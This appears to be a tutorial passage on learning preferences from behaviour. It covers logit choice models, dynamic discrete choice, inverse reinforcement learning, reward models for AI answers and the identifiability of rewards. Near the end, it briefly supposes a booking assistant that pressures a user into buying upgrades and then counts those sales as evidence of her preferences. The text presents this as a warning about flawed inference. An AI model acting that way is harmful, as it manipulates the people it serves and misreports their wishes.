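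The formula comes from random utility models, which the economist Daniel McFadden set out in 1973. In these models Ana never makes a mistake. On each trip she takes the option with the highest total $u(a) + \varepsilon(a)$, where $\varepsilon(a)$ is a part of her utility that varies from trip to trip and that only she knows about, such as a heavy suitcase or a friend on the same train. If the $\varepsilon$ terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a long right tail, her choices follow the logit formula exactly. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives the proof, which is short when $\sigma = 1$. The total utility of option $i$ falls below $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-(x-u_i)})$. To find the chance that option $k$ comes out on top, take the probability density of its total at $x$, multiply by the chance that every other total is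 lower, and add up over all $x$:

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{u_k - x} \exp\!\left(-e^{-x} S\right) dx = \frac{e^{u_k}}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_i e^{u_i}.$$

Modellers chose the Gumbel distribution largely for convenience, because it gives an exact formula for the choice probabilities. With the more familiar normal distribution, the computer has to approximate every probability.

The same formula fits an agent who has no hidden reasons and sometimes takes the worse option by mistake. We can't distinguish her from an agent who always has a reason by looking only at their choices, but the difference matters to anyone acting on the estimate. A booking assistant should steer Ana back to the train if her one flight was a mistake, but if she had a reason to fly that day, it should find out the reason.

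The logit formula goes wrong when options resemble one another. Suppose a second company starts running identical trains on Ana's line. With a gap of 1, the formula raises her chance of going by rail from 73% to 84%, although rail travel is no better than before. This happens because the formula gives each company's train its own independent $\varepsilon$, whereas a heavy suitcase would favour both trains at once. Drivers also choose among many near-identical routes. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of travel research, explains that routes sharing most of their roads have correlated utilities, and describes several more elaborate models that correct for this.

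### Bayes' rule applied to Ana's trips

Take two hypotheses about Ana that the observer considers equally likely at first. On one, the train's utility exceeds the plane's by 1, and on the other it falls short by 1. With $\sigma = 1$, they give a single train trip probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and two trips 0.534 and 0.072. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she prefers the train is now

$$\frac{0.534}{0.534 + 0.072} \approx 0.88.$$

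Each further train trip would multiply the odds in favour of this hypothesis by $e$ (about 2.7), and each flight would divide them by $e$. A flight on the third trip would therefore lower the probability from 0.88 to 0.73.

Now add the possibility that Ana believed the flights cancelled on both days, and so took the train for certain. If all three hypotheses start out equally likely, the result changes completely:

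| Hypothesis | Probability of two train trips | Posterior with two hypotheses | Posterior with three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the train by 1 | 0.534 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Prefers the plane by 1 | 0.072 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Believed the flights cancelled | 1 | not considered | 0.62 |

The false belief ends up more probable than a noisy preference for the train because it made both trips certain, while the noisy preference left a fair chance that Ana would fly at least once. The probability that she prefers the train was one third before the trips and is still one third after them, so the observer has learned almost nothing about her preferences from evidence that looked quite strong.

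Much of this depends on the starting probabilities and noise parameter that the observer supplied. Being misled on two separate days is unusual, so equal starting probabilities give the false belief too much weight. If it starts at 5% and the other two hypotheses share the rest equally, it ends at 15%, and a preference for the train ends at 75%. With equal starting probabilities but $\sigma = 0.25$, a preference for the train predicts the two trips almost as well as the false belief does, so the preference ends at 49% and the false belief at 51%.

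A better-chosen observation helps more than adjusting these figures. Suppose Ana takes the train a third time, and the observer knows she first saw her flight listed on the departures board. If the hypothesis that she was misled earlier assumes she prefers the plane by 1 unit of utility, the probability that she prefers the train rises from 0.33 to 0.58. This one informed trip is far stronger evidence of her preference than the first two combined.

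### Choices that pay off later

Some choices make sense only because of their later effects. If Ana pays €100 for a railcard that makes later tickets cheaper, an observer who considers that day alone will think she wasted her money. A Markov decision process models such choices. It consists of a set of states, the actions open to the agent in each state, the probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward function $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The utility of a course of behaviour is the discounted sum of its rewards.

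To choose well, the agent must know what each state is worth to her if she acts well from then on. That value, $V(s)$, satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a), \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s').$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ now plus the expected value of the state it leads to. A railcard has a low $r$ on the day of purchase but may have a high $Q$. To allow for noise, the modeller puts $Q$ in place of $u$ in the logit formula. The agent will face random influences in the future as well, and the value of a state should reflect them, so a smoother function takes the place of the maximum:

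$$V(s) = \sigma \log \sum_a \exp(Q(s,a)/\sigma).$$

Economists call these models dynamic discrete choice models. The standard example is the work of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher decided whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) used ten years of Zurcher's records, with 8,156 monthly observations on 104 buses, to infer what Zurcher thought an ageing engine cost the company. Those costs included the lost goodwill of passengers stranded by a breakdown, which accounts don't record.

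If mileage were all that mattered to Zurcher, the best policy would be to replace every engine at the same mileage. In the full records of 162 buses, replacements happened anywhere between about 82,000 and 387,000 miles. Rust attributed this variation to information that Zurcher had and the economist lacked, such as a driver's report that a bus was running smoothly or a shortage of free service bays. In his model, Zurcher's decisions are optimal given what he knew, but look random to someone who sees only the records. Adding random error to the decisions instead would have meant assuming both that Zurcher optimises and that he randomly fails to.

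Rust's method has two nested loops. The inner loop solves the Bellman equation for a trial set of costs, and the outer loop then changes the costs to make Zurcher's recorded decisions more probable. On a personal computer of the time, one pass over about 16,000 observations took around four minutes. The method estimated the cost of replacing an engine at 9.8 units of noise. A replacement actually cost about $8,062, so one unit is worth roughly $826. At that rate, each further 5,000 miles on an engine adds about $2 to its monthly running cost.

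That figure depends heavily on how far ahead Zurcher is assumed to look. Rust also fitted a version with $\beta = 0$, in which Zurcher considers only the current month. By the same conversion, the same replacements then imply an extra monthly cost of about $78 instead of $2. A manager who plans for years will replace an engine to save a little every month, but one who ignores the future will do so only when a single month's saving covers the price.

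Rust concluded that he could clearly reject the short-sighted version. That version did fit significantly worse in the pooled data, but the result narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold in one of the two groups of buses he tested separately. Ferrall (2021), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, recoded the model, reprocessed the raw records and found two types of error in the original analysis. The evidence for Zurcher's foresight is therefore weaker than its place in the textbooks suggests.

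The method also assumes that, for a given mileage, the hidden influences in one month are unrelated to those in the next. Rust admits this is a strong assumption. Multiplying the probabilities of Ana's two trips required a similar assumption. If she had a sprained ankle on both days and the train involved less walking, her second trip added little new evidence.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

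Rust described his study as the "inverse" of ordinary maintenance research, which starts from known costs and works out the best policy. Computer scientists came to the same problem from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. Developers often cannot write down a suitable reward for a task such as clearing a table, but they can watch people do it. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning, the task of recovering a reward function from observed behaviour. They wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to find reward functions for artificial agents to maximise.

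Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, so every method needs a rule for choosing among them. Ng and Russell looked for a reward under which the demonstrator's behaviour beat every alternative by a clear margin. The main objection, which Rawat and Rust (2026) report in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, and the modeller's features always leave out something the demonstrator cared about, so the demonstrated behaviour has no clear margin over the alternatives.

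Two probabilistic methods followed. Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir proposed the first, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, in 2007. It extends the calculation above from three hypotheses about Ana to whole reward functions. The observer assigns a starting probability to each reward function, uses the logit formula to calculate how probable the observed actions would be under it, and applies Bayes' rule. There are too many reward functions to list, so a computer samples them at random in proportion to their final probabilities. The observer ends up with a range of plausible reward functions instead of a single answer.

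Brian Ziebart and colleagues developed the maximum-entropy form in 2008 and 2010. It considers every pattern of behaviour that matches the demonstrator's average on each of several measurable features, such as minutes spent travelling. It then selects the pattern with the highest entropy, meaning the most random one, because choosing any other would mean assuming some regularity that the averages do not support. The selected pattern follows the logit formula with the smoothed Bellman equation. Kang proves that, with matching settings, it gives exactly the same choice probabilities as Rust's model of hidden influences. An observer therefore could not tell which model is true from any record of states and actions, however long.

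Inferring a reward is useful for predicting behaviour when circumstances change. For routine predictions, it may be enough to copy people's past behaviour, which is simpler. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied too little to show how people would react to a lower one. A model that only copied past purchases could not predict that reaction. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues that estimated Danish consumers' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated other taxes. In the simulations, lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol left most citizens better off, raised more revenue and cut emissions.

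### One estimation loop, step by step

Suppose Ana can walk from home to the station in three ways. The direct road takes 6 minutes. She can also walk 2 minutes to a bridge and continue either along the river, which takes 2 more minutes, or through the market, which takes 4 more. An observer has seen ten walks: six by the river, two through the market and two by the direct road. They lasted 4.8 minutes on average. The observer assumes that each minute of walking gives Ana a reward of $-\theta$ and wants to estimate $\theta$, how much she dislikes each minute. The noise parameter is 1, and the walks are short enough to need no discounting.

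1. **Guess.** Start with $\theta = 0$, so that time doesn't matter to her.
2. **Work backwards.** At the bridge, both ways on have a total reward of 0, so the smoothed Bellman equation gives the bridge a value of $\log(e^0 + e^0) = \log 2$, about 0.69. The direct road has a value of 0.
3. **Find the choice probabilities.** The logit formula sends her to the bridge with probability $2/(2+1)$, or two thirds. From there she is equally likely to go either way, so each of the three routes has probability one third.
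4. **Work forwards.** On these probabilities her average walk would last $(6+4+6)/3 \approx 5.33$ minutes.
5. **Compare and adjust.** The predicted walk is 0.53 minutes longer than the real one, so she must dislike walking more than the guess implied. Raise $\theta$ by 0.53 and return to the second step.

With the new $\theta$, the river route has a probability of 59% and the predicted average is 4.82 minutes. The next adjustment brings $\theta$ to 0.55 and the average to 4.80, where the loop can stop. The log-likelihood measures how probable the observed walks are under the model. Its slope, per walk, is the difference used in the last step, so matching the average is the same task as finding the best-fitting $\theta$.

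The final model gives the river 60% and the other two routes 20% each. Other patterns would also average 4.8 minutes, such as 60% by the river and 40% through the market. The maximum-entropy method splits the remaining 40% evenly between the market and the direct road because they take equally long and time is the only feature in the model.

The bridge starts with a value of 0.69, although no route from it has a reward above 0, because she can still choose between two routes there and one of them may appeal to her on the day. Ramachandran and Amir's method uses the ordinary Bellman equation, which leaves out the value of having this choice. With $\theta = 0$ it would give the direct road a probability of one half and each bridge route only a quarter. Rawat and Rust call this label bias, meaning that paths with fewer branches get more probability even when their total rewards are equal.

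### Comparisons between AI answers

When people compare two answers from a language model, developers usually analyse their choices with the two-option logit formula. In this setting it carries the names of Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. *ToolRM* (2025), which trains reward models for AI systems that use software tools, uses a model in which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B, for a given prompt, depends only on the difference between their rewards:

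$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

With the train as A and the plane as B, this is the formula for Ana when $\sigma = 1$. The reward $r$ comes from a neural network, typically a language model whose final layer has been replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the network to make people's recorded choices more probable. If the network scores the preferred answer 1 point above the other, it gives that choice a probability of 0.73, and the correction is small. At 1 point below, the probability is 0.27 and the correction is almost three times as large. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on differences in reward.

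Only differences between scores count, so adding 10 points to the score of every answer to a given prompt changes nothing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) makes the same point about shifting the whole scale. So if a poem scores 3 and a tax calculation scores 2, this does not show that people liked the poem more, because nobody compared the two. *ToolRM* adds a training term that keeps rewards centred on zero, but this does not supply the missing comparisons.

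The noise also means something different here, because a reward model usually pools many people's judgements, whereas Ana's choices were hers alone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that two reasonable annotators may disagree, and that an annotator may reward confidence even when an answer is wrong. If 73% of annotators firmly prefer one answer and 27% firmly prefer the other, the model learns a gap of 1, the same mild preference it would learn from a single person who wavered in those proportions, even though none of the annotators has a mild preference.

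A choice also doesn't show the reasons for it. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a preference label doesn't show which qualities of an answer mattered or how much, so the model has to infer this from patterns across many similar pairs. An observer of Ana's trips has the same difficulty working out how much comfort and emissions each mattered to her.

### The Google Maps study

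The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning models the routes people take by road. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) treats the world's road network as a Markov decision process with about 200 million states, in which each state is a stretch of road and each action is a turn. Google researchers trained reward models on 110 million trips by users of the app's navigation mode. The largest model had 360 million parameters, most of them adjustments to the reward for individual stretches of road.

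Inferring rewards suits route planning because every destination creates a new decision process. A program that copied drivers' turns would have to learn separately what to do at each junction for each destination. Rewards for each stretch of road apply to any journey, so a program can store them and search for the best route when somebody asks for one.

Running the full estimation loop over so many roads would have taken too long, so the researchers modelled noisy choices only near the driver's route and assumed the single best path beyond that. In their tests, the most accurate version used ten noisy steps and trained 70% faster than the full maximum-entropy method. They suggest that drivers may plan similarly, carefully for the next few turns and only roughly after that.

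The study reports an improvement in "route quality" of 16 to 24%. Barnes (2023), in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, explains that this is the relative increase in how often the suggested route exactly matches the one a person took. The baseline is Google's earlier method, which used predicted travel time plus hand-set penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads.

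| | Earlier method | Learned rewards | Relative gain reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, worldwide | 42.8% exact matches | 49.6% exact matches | 15.9% |
| Scooters and other two-wheelers, test cities | 44.8% exact matches | 55.6% exact matches | 24.1% |

For cars, about seven more trips in every hundred matched exactly, but half still did not. Exact matching is a strict standard, since one different side street counts as a failure. Overlap between the suggested and actual routes is a more lenient measure, and for cars it rose only from 69% to 72% worldwide. The researchers had no worldwide data for two-wheelers, so the 24% is not a worldwide figure.

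None of these figures measures time saved or whether drivers were happier with their routes. Barnes mentions "intuitive wins" for users in live experiments but gives no numbers. The trips also came from people who were using navigation at the time, and some presumably took a road because the app told them to. A match may therefore show only that a driver follows instructions, not which route the driver prefers.

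Much of the gain came from the adjustments to single stretches of road. In the nine test cities, a simple model of general road features matched 45.5% of car trips, and one with a separate parameter for each stretch matched 49.3%. In Nottingham, for example, Google's map marked a road as private because it had a gate, and the app sent drivers on a long detour. But the gate was almost never closed and drivers regularly went through, so the model gave that stretch a large positive reward.

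The suggested route improved, but the reward made up for the map's error about whether the road was open. It does not show that drivers in Nottingham like the gate, since they wanted a short drive and knew they could get through. A model that can only change rewards will record such an error as a preference. The researchers acknowledge that some of the rewards their method learns do not reflect what users want, and Tran and colleagues warn that a model that reproduces people's current routes may not predict what they will do when a road closes or a toll changes.

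## What behaviour leaves undetermined about preferences

Google's model assigned the gate in Nottingham a large positive reward because it could not otherwise explain the drivers' route. More trips would not have corrected the mistake, since every further driver who went through the gate would have seemed to confirm it. This is a problem of identifiability. A preference ordering or reward function is identifiable if enough data could single it out.

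An agent's choices may not reveal its preferences, for three reasons. Different rewards can produce the same choices, so an observer may be unable to tell which reward the agent has, even knowing exactly how the agent turns rewards into choices. If the observer does not know how rational the agent is, almost any reward will fit the choices. And if the observer has the wrong model of the agent, the data may strongly support a reward that the agent does not have.

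Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, ask whether every reward function that fits the data gives the same answer for the observer's purpose. If so, the observer can use any of them. But if they lead to different predictions in a new situation, the observer needs more than the data to choose among them.

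### Different rewards, the same behaviour

Suppose Ana has a flat in the city and a cottage by the sea. Each day she either stays where she is or travels to the other place. Her discount factor $\beta$ is 0.5, so a reward tomorrow counts half as much as one today. Consider two reward functions she might have:

| Where Ana is | What she does | Likes the sea | Likes the journey out |
|---|---|---|---|
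| City | Stays | 0 | 0 |
| City | Travels to the sea | 3 | 7 |
| Sea | Stays | 4 | 0 |
| Sea | Travels to the city | −1 | −9 |

In the first, a night by the sea has a value of 4, a night in the city 0 and any journey −1. In the second, Ana doesn't care where she sleeps, but she loves travelling to the sea and hates travelling back.

Both functions predict the same behaviour. If she likes the sea, staying there for good is worth $4 + 2 + 1 + \dots = 8$, so leaving the city today is worth $3 + 0.5 \times 8 = 7$. If she likes the journey out, staying by the sea is worth 0 and leaving the city today is worth $7 + 0 = 7$. Either way, waiting a day before she leaves halves the value to 3.5. Once she is by the sea, staying beats going back by 5.5 under both functions. With the noise parameter at 1, a Boltzmann-rational Ana therefore leaves on 97% of the days she wakes up in the city and stays on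 99.6% of the days she wakes up by the sea.

The second function comes from the first by potential shaping. Give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. Then add to the reward for each step the discounted potential of the state it leads to, minus the potential of the state it starts from:

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here the city has potential 0 and the sea has potential 8, so the journey out gains $0.5 \times 8 - 0 = 4$. If an action can lead to several states, use their average potential. Over a whole course of behaviour, almost everything added cancels out:

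$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \beta^t\bigl(\beta\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Each later potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the potential of the starting state remains. That potential is the same whatever Ana does next, so the value of every option changes by the same amount. This affects neither her best choice nor her choice probabilities.

If the potential is the same everywhere, shaping just adds a constant to every reward. Subtracting 4 from each entry in the first column turns a liking for the sea into a dislike of the city. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives a basic example of this ambiguity, in which an agent that moves from A to B may like B or dislike A.

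Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping never changes which behaviour is optimal. For models like Rust's, Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar established in 2002 that no other change to the reward function leaves the choices the same. In Kang's restatement, if the environment and the discount factor are fixed, two reward functions give the same choice probabilities exactly when they differ by potential-based shaping.

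*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that even knowing all the choice probabilities leaves one number per state undetermined. An observer can assign any value to each state, and exactly one reward function will produce both those values and those probabilities. Ana's table has four rewards, but her behaviour gives only two facts, how often she leaves the city and how often she leaves the sea, so one number for each place remains undetermined. A reward model for AI answers likewise has one undetermined number per prompt.

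### When the difference matters

Suppose a tenant takes the cottage from the second night on, so Ana has to return the day after she arrives. If she likes the sea, the round trip is worth $3 - 0.5 \times 1 = 2.5$. If she likes the journey out, it is worth $7 - 0.5 \times 9 = 2.5$. Both functions predict that she will still go, so the ambiguity doesn't affect the prediction here.

But suppose a booking assistant plans for her with a discount factor of 0.9. With the first reward function, it values the round trip at $3 - 0.9 = 2.1$ and books it, but with the second it gets $7 - 8.1 = -1.1$ and does not. The shaping terms cancel only when the planner uses the same discount factor as the shaping, so a reward function learned from an impatient person can lead a patient planner to the wrong choice.

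Random events create another ambiguity, which Skalse and colleagues call redistribution. Suppose one in ten trains to the sea is late. Ana's reward for the journey might be 3 whether or not the train is late, or it might be 5 for an on-time train and −15 for a late one. The average is 3 in both cases, so she behaves the same. If a new timetable makes half the trains late, the average stays at 3 in the first case but falls to −5 in the second, and she stops going.

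Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Wherever an action's consequences have changed, for any average reward you choose, some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives the action that average in the new environment. The observer can avoid this by assuming that rewards depend only on the state and the action, and not on what happens next. For Ana, this means assuming that a late train bothers her no more than a punctual one.

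They also work out what other kinds of data would leave open if the observer had an unlimited supply:

| Data | What stays open |
|---|---|
| Behaviour of an agent that takes every best action and no others | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational agent | Shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of whole courses of behaviour | Shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, and rewards for steps that never occur |
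| Noisy comparisons of stretches of any length | Only rewards for impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of stretches of any length | At least the scale of the rewards, as well as rewards for impossible steps |

Noisy comparisons reveal more about an agent's preferences than error-free ones, because the frequency of mistakes shows how much more the agent values one option than the other. But this works only if the mistakes follow the assumed formula exactly and the observer sees each comparison many times.

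### Fixing the free numbers

Magnac and Thesmar's remedy is to fix the reward of one action in every state, after which the other rewards follow from the choice probabilities. Kang describes this as a normalization that does not limit which preferences the model can represent. That is fair as long as nothing else changes. But if an economist sets the reward for staying to zero in both of Ana's homes, the method returns the second column of her table. If she likes the sea, the economist will predict her present behaviour perfectly and still give bad advice to the patient planner. The method recovers her preferences only if the economist knows the reward they fix.

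A better remedy is to observe the same preferences under different conditions. Suppose Ana's friend Bea has the same rewards but a discount factor of 0.9. If they both like the sea, Bea leaves the city on 98% of the days she wakes up there. If they both like the journey out, she leaves on only 67%, because she loses little by waiting a day. We can therefore use Bea's behaviour to distinguish between two explanations, which no amount of data on Ana would let us do.

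Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can infer a reward function, up to an added constant, from the behaviour of two agents who share it but have different discount factors or act in sufficiently different environments. The observer must know each agent's discount factor and the noise parameter. These are large assumptions to make about two people. The observer can partly check them, because if no reward function fits both agents, at least one assumption is false. The method becomes unreliable when the two environments are very similar, because small errors in the estimated choice probabilities can then produce large errors in the rewards.

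In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turn the condition into a test that a computer can run on the transition probabilities. They also find that the remedy always fails if part of the environment, such as the weather, changes regardless of what anyone does. The reward then remains undetermined however many agents are observed. Ana may enjoy sunshine, but she cannot bring it about by travelling, so her choices need not show that she enjoys it.

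That failure may not matter for prediction. In one experiment by Rolland and colleagues, agents moved around a grid while a random wind pushed them. The reward stayed ambiguous however many agents the researchers observed. After they had observed four agents in different winds, though, a fifth added no information, and the recovered reward was good enough to train an optimal agent for a wind that none of the four had faced. They prove that, in general, the ambiguity is harmless in a new environment exactly when observing an agent there would not further narrow down the possible rewards.

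The observer can also restrict what the reward may depend on. In a model of a firm deciding how much to invest, random shocks to productivity made the reward unidentifiable. But an observer who assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment could recover the weights exactly. This works if the list of features is right. If the list for Ana left out emissions, the observer would attribute her concern for the climate to some other feature.

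Shehab and colleagues use simplicity to choose among the rewards that fit an agent's behaviour. For an agent whose rewards may change over time, they give an efficient algorithm that finds an explanation with the fewest changes. This is a reasonable way to break ties, but it assumes the observer knows the agent's decision rule. Simplicity helps much less when the observer must also infer that rule.

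### Unknown rationality

People make mistakes, often the same ones repeatedly. To infer someone's preferences from imperfect behaviour, an observer has to separate what that person wants from how well they pursue it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour alone cannot determine how to separate the two.

They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner is a rule that takes a reward function and returns a policy, which is a complete description of what the person does in every situation. It contains all her rationality, habits and biases. A pair $(p, R)$ fits a policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. Many pairs fit Ana's two train trips:

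| Planner | Reward for the train | Reward for the plane |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the best option | 1 | 0 |
| Takes the worst option | −1 | 0 |
| Takes the train whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 |
| Books whatever the website lists first, which is the train | 0 | 1 |

The second row reverses both the reward and the planner. The reversals cancel because a perfect maximizer of a reward and a perfect minimizer of its opposite do the same things in every situation. The third row illustrates a more general result: any reward function fits any policy, because some planner produces that policy whatever the reward is.

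Observing Ana in more environments does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation. The ambiguity is harmless for predicting Ana's own behaviour, since the first two rows always agree. But it is extremely harmful for an assistant that takes only the reward and pursues it competently, because the assistant would book trains if it used the first row and avoid them if it used the second. Whatever such an assistant does, its shortfall is at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits Ana's behaviour.

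### Why simplicity does not help

The natural reply is that a perfect minimizer is an absurd explanation and that we should prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Here $K(p,R)$ is the complexity of a pair and $K(\pi)$ is the complexity of the policy.

1. Any pair that fits also produces the policy, because a program can simply run the planner on the reward. So $K(\pi)$ is at most $K(p,R)$ plus a small constant.
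2. A short program can turn the policy into a pair that fits. It defines a planner that always returns $\pi$ and sets every reward to zero. The complexity of this empty pair is therefore at most $K(\pi)$ plus another small constant.
3. Together these make the empty pair almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits, whatever that is.

The same argument covers two other degenerate pairs. In one, Ana perfectly maximizes a reward of 1 for doing whatever she does and 0 for anything else. In the other, she perfectly minimizes the negative of that reward.

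Simplicity fails at the second step. The program can reproduce what Ana does without recording which of her actions were mistakes, but the split we want must include that information. It would have to describe, for example, how strongly irrelevant numbers influence what a person will pay, and why this influence seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit, so one that needed just 20 extra bits to describe Ana's biases would be about a million times less probable.

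This last part is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann could not prove that a reasonable split is more complex than the degenerate ones, because nobody has a formal definition of a reasonable split. They argue that such a split must contain many choices that the policy does not settle, because people disagree about what counts as irrational and may change their minds after hearing an argument. But they do prove that simplicity cannot separate the right reward from its opposite. Adding two minus signs to a program that produces any pair makes it produce the reversed pair, so both have nearly the same complexity.

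The proofs depend on the programming language, because someone could design one in which the right answer is the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring one that can express operations such as negation briefly, as ordinary languages can. Counting running time as well as length does not help, because the degenerate pairs are still simple by that measure. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes the three degenerate pairs above, but a program could get around this by using one of them in half of all situations and another in the rest.

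### Assumptions about how people choose

Resource-rational models treat people as making the best use of limited time, memory and attention. If Ana books the first train on the list because comparing flights is tedious, she is not making a mistake, since finding a better option would have taken more effort than it was worth. These models exclude the perfect minimizer by assumption, and they can explain many biases without a separate rule for each.

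They also introduce a new unknown, the cost of thinking. If Ana skips a search that would have saved her €20, she may dislike searching enough to give up more than €20 to avoid it, or she may not have expected to save anything. An observer needs separate evidence, such as how long a search takes her, to tell these apart. Armstrong and Mindermann add that some biases look efficient only in the environments in which humans evolved. To use that fact, the observer would have to reconstruct those environments and assume that people want roughly what evolution favoured. Armstrong and Mindermann consider that assumption plainly false.

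Researchers can also estimate the biases from data. Owain Evans and colleagues infer preferences jointly with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning. This can work if the observer has a short list of possible biases and each one leaves a distinctive pattern. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a later project that starts from a noisily rational planner and adapts it to a person's systematic errors. Both approaches exclude the perfect minimizer before looking at any data, by leaving it off the list or by starting far from it, and then use the data to help choose among the remaining planners.

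Armstrong and Mindermann call such starting points normative assumptions because they specify what counts as a mistake. People make these assumptions all the time. For example, everyone takes it as an error when Bernheim's American visitors to London step into the road, although their behaviour would also fit people who wanted to be hit. People often agree in these judgements, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour. Writing those assumptions down would make it possible to infer preferences from behaviour, but only as far as the assumptions are correct, which cannot be checked from any record of choices.

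Looking inside the agent may help. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and stays in against Bob, who is playing very confidently. She may want his money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect him to win because he seems so confident. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether its decision depended on the cards or on Bob's confidence. Even then, we would have to be sure that a variable labelled "chance of winning" measured that, and nobody has such labels for a human brain.

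A wrong split between what a person prefers and how she chooses can also hide an assistant's own influence. Suppose a booking assistant pressures Ana into buying upgrades. Her purchases fit both the explanation that she likes upgrades and the explanation that the assistant has overridden her preferences. If the assistant assumes that she always acts rationally, it will infer that she likes upgrades and count the sales it pressured her into as successes.

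### The wrong model of the agent

Researchers usually avoid the problem of unknown rationality by assuming an answer, most often that people are Boltzmann-rational. This gives a definite result that may be wrong. Suppose Ana would rather fly but always books the first option on the list, which is the train. If the observer considers only the two hypotheses from the previous section, that she prefers the train by 1 or the plane by 1, ten such bookings raise the odds that she prefers the train by a factor of about 22,000. Boltzmann rationality treats mistakes as independent, so ten identical ones in a row are very unlikely, and each further booking makes the observer more certain of the wrong answer.

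Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which wrong assumptions are safe. Let $f$ be the assumed rule that turns a reward into behaviour, and $g$ the rule the agent actually follows. With unlimited data, the observer ends up with a reward $R_h$ that satisfies

$$f(R_h) = g(R^*),$$

where $R^*$ is the agent's true reward. Suppose first that $f$ passes a basic test: whenever it is the right rule, it leads the observer to a reward equivalent to the true one. Then a wrong $f$ is safe exactly when $g$ amounts to applying $f$ to an equivalent reward. Two rewards count as equivalent here if, for example, they rank all possible policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate prove that this happens exactly when the rewards differ only by shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number.

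An error in the noise parameter passes this test. If the observer assumes 1 and the truth is 2, every estimated reward is half its true size, but the ranking stays the same. Booking the first option on the list fails the test, because Ana's choice then depends on the website and not on her rewards. An error in the discount factor can also be serious, since Rust's estimate of running costs depended heavily on the discount factor.

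This analysis classifies errors as safe or unsafe but does not measure how bad the unsafe ones are. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore measures the distance between the true reward and the inferred one. It first removes the effects of shaping and redistribution and rescales both rewards to the same size, because changes such as doubling every reward alter the numbers but not the ranking of policies. The resulting distance runs from 0, when the two rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in exactly the opposite order.

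They conclude that a very slight error in the model can produce a very large error in the reward. Suppose, for example, that Ana slightly prefers the train and would take it 51% of the time if she followed the logit formula, but a small habit that the model leaves out lowers this to 49%. The observer infers that she prefers the plane, and the distance jumps from 0 to 1, although her behaviour changed by only two percentage points.

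Choice frequencies near 50% can come from a strong preference with a lot of noise, so they don't show that Ana hardly cares which she takes. This weakens the objection that such a mistake matters little to her and that the measure ignores the size of her preferences. A better objection is that the result covers the worst case and does not show how often real data lead to large errors. There is still good reason to worry, because Skalse and Abate cite evidence that human behaviour differs detectably from behaviour simulated with the standard models. They expect that no model of human behaviour will ever be completely accurate.

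More detailed models reduce the problem but do not remove it. Observing people in several environments can expose it, because if the model is wrong, there may be no single reward that fits the behaviour in all of them. The observer would then know that something was wrong, but not whether the error was in the model of the agent, the list of options or the assumption that everyone shared the same rewards.

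### Agents that are still learning

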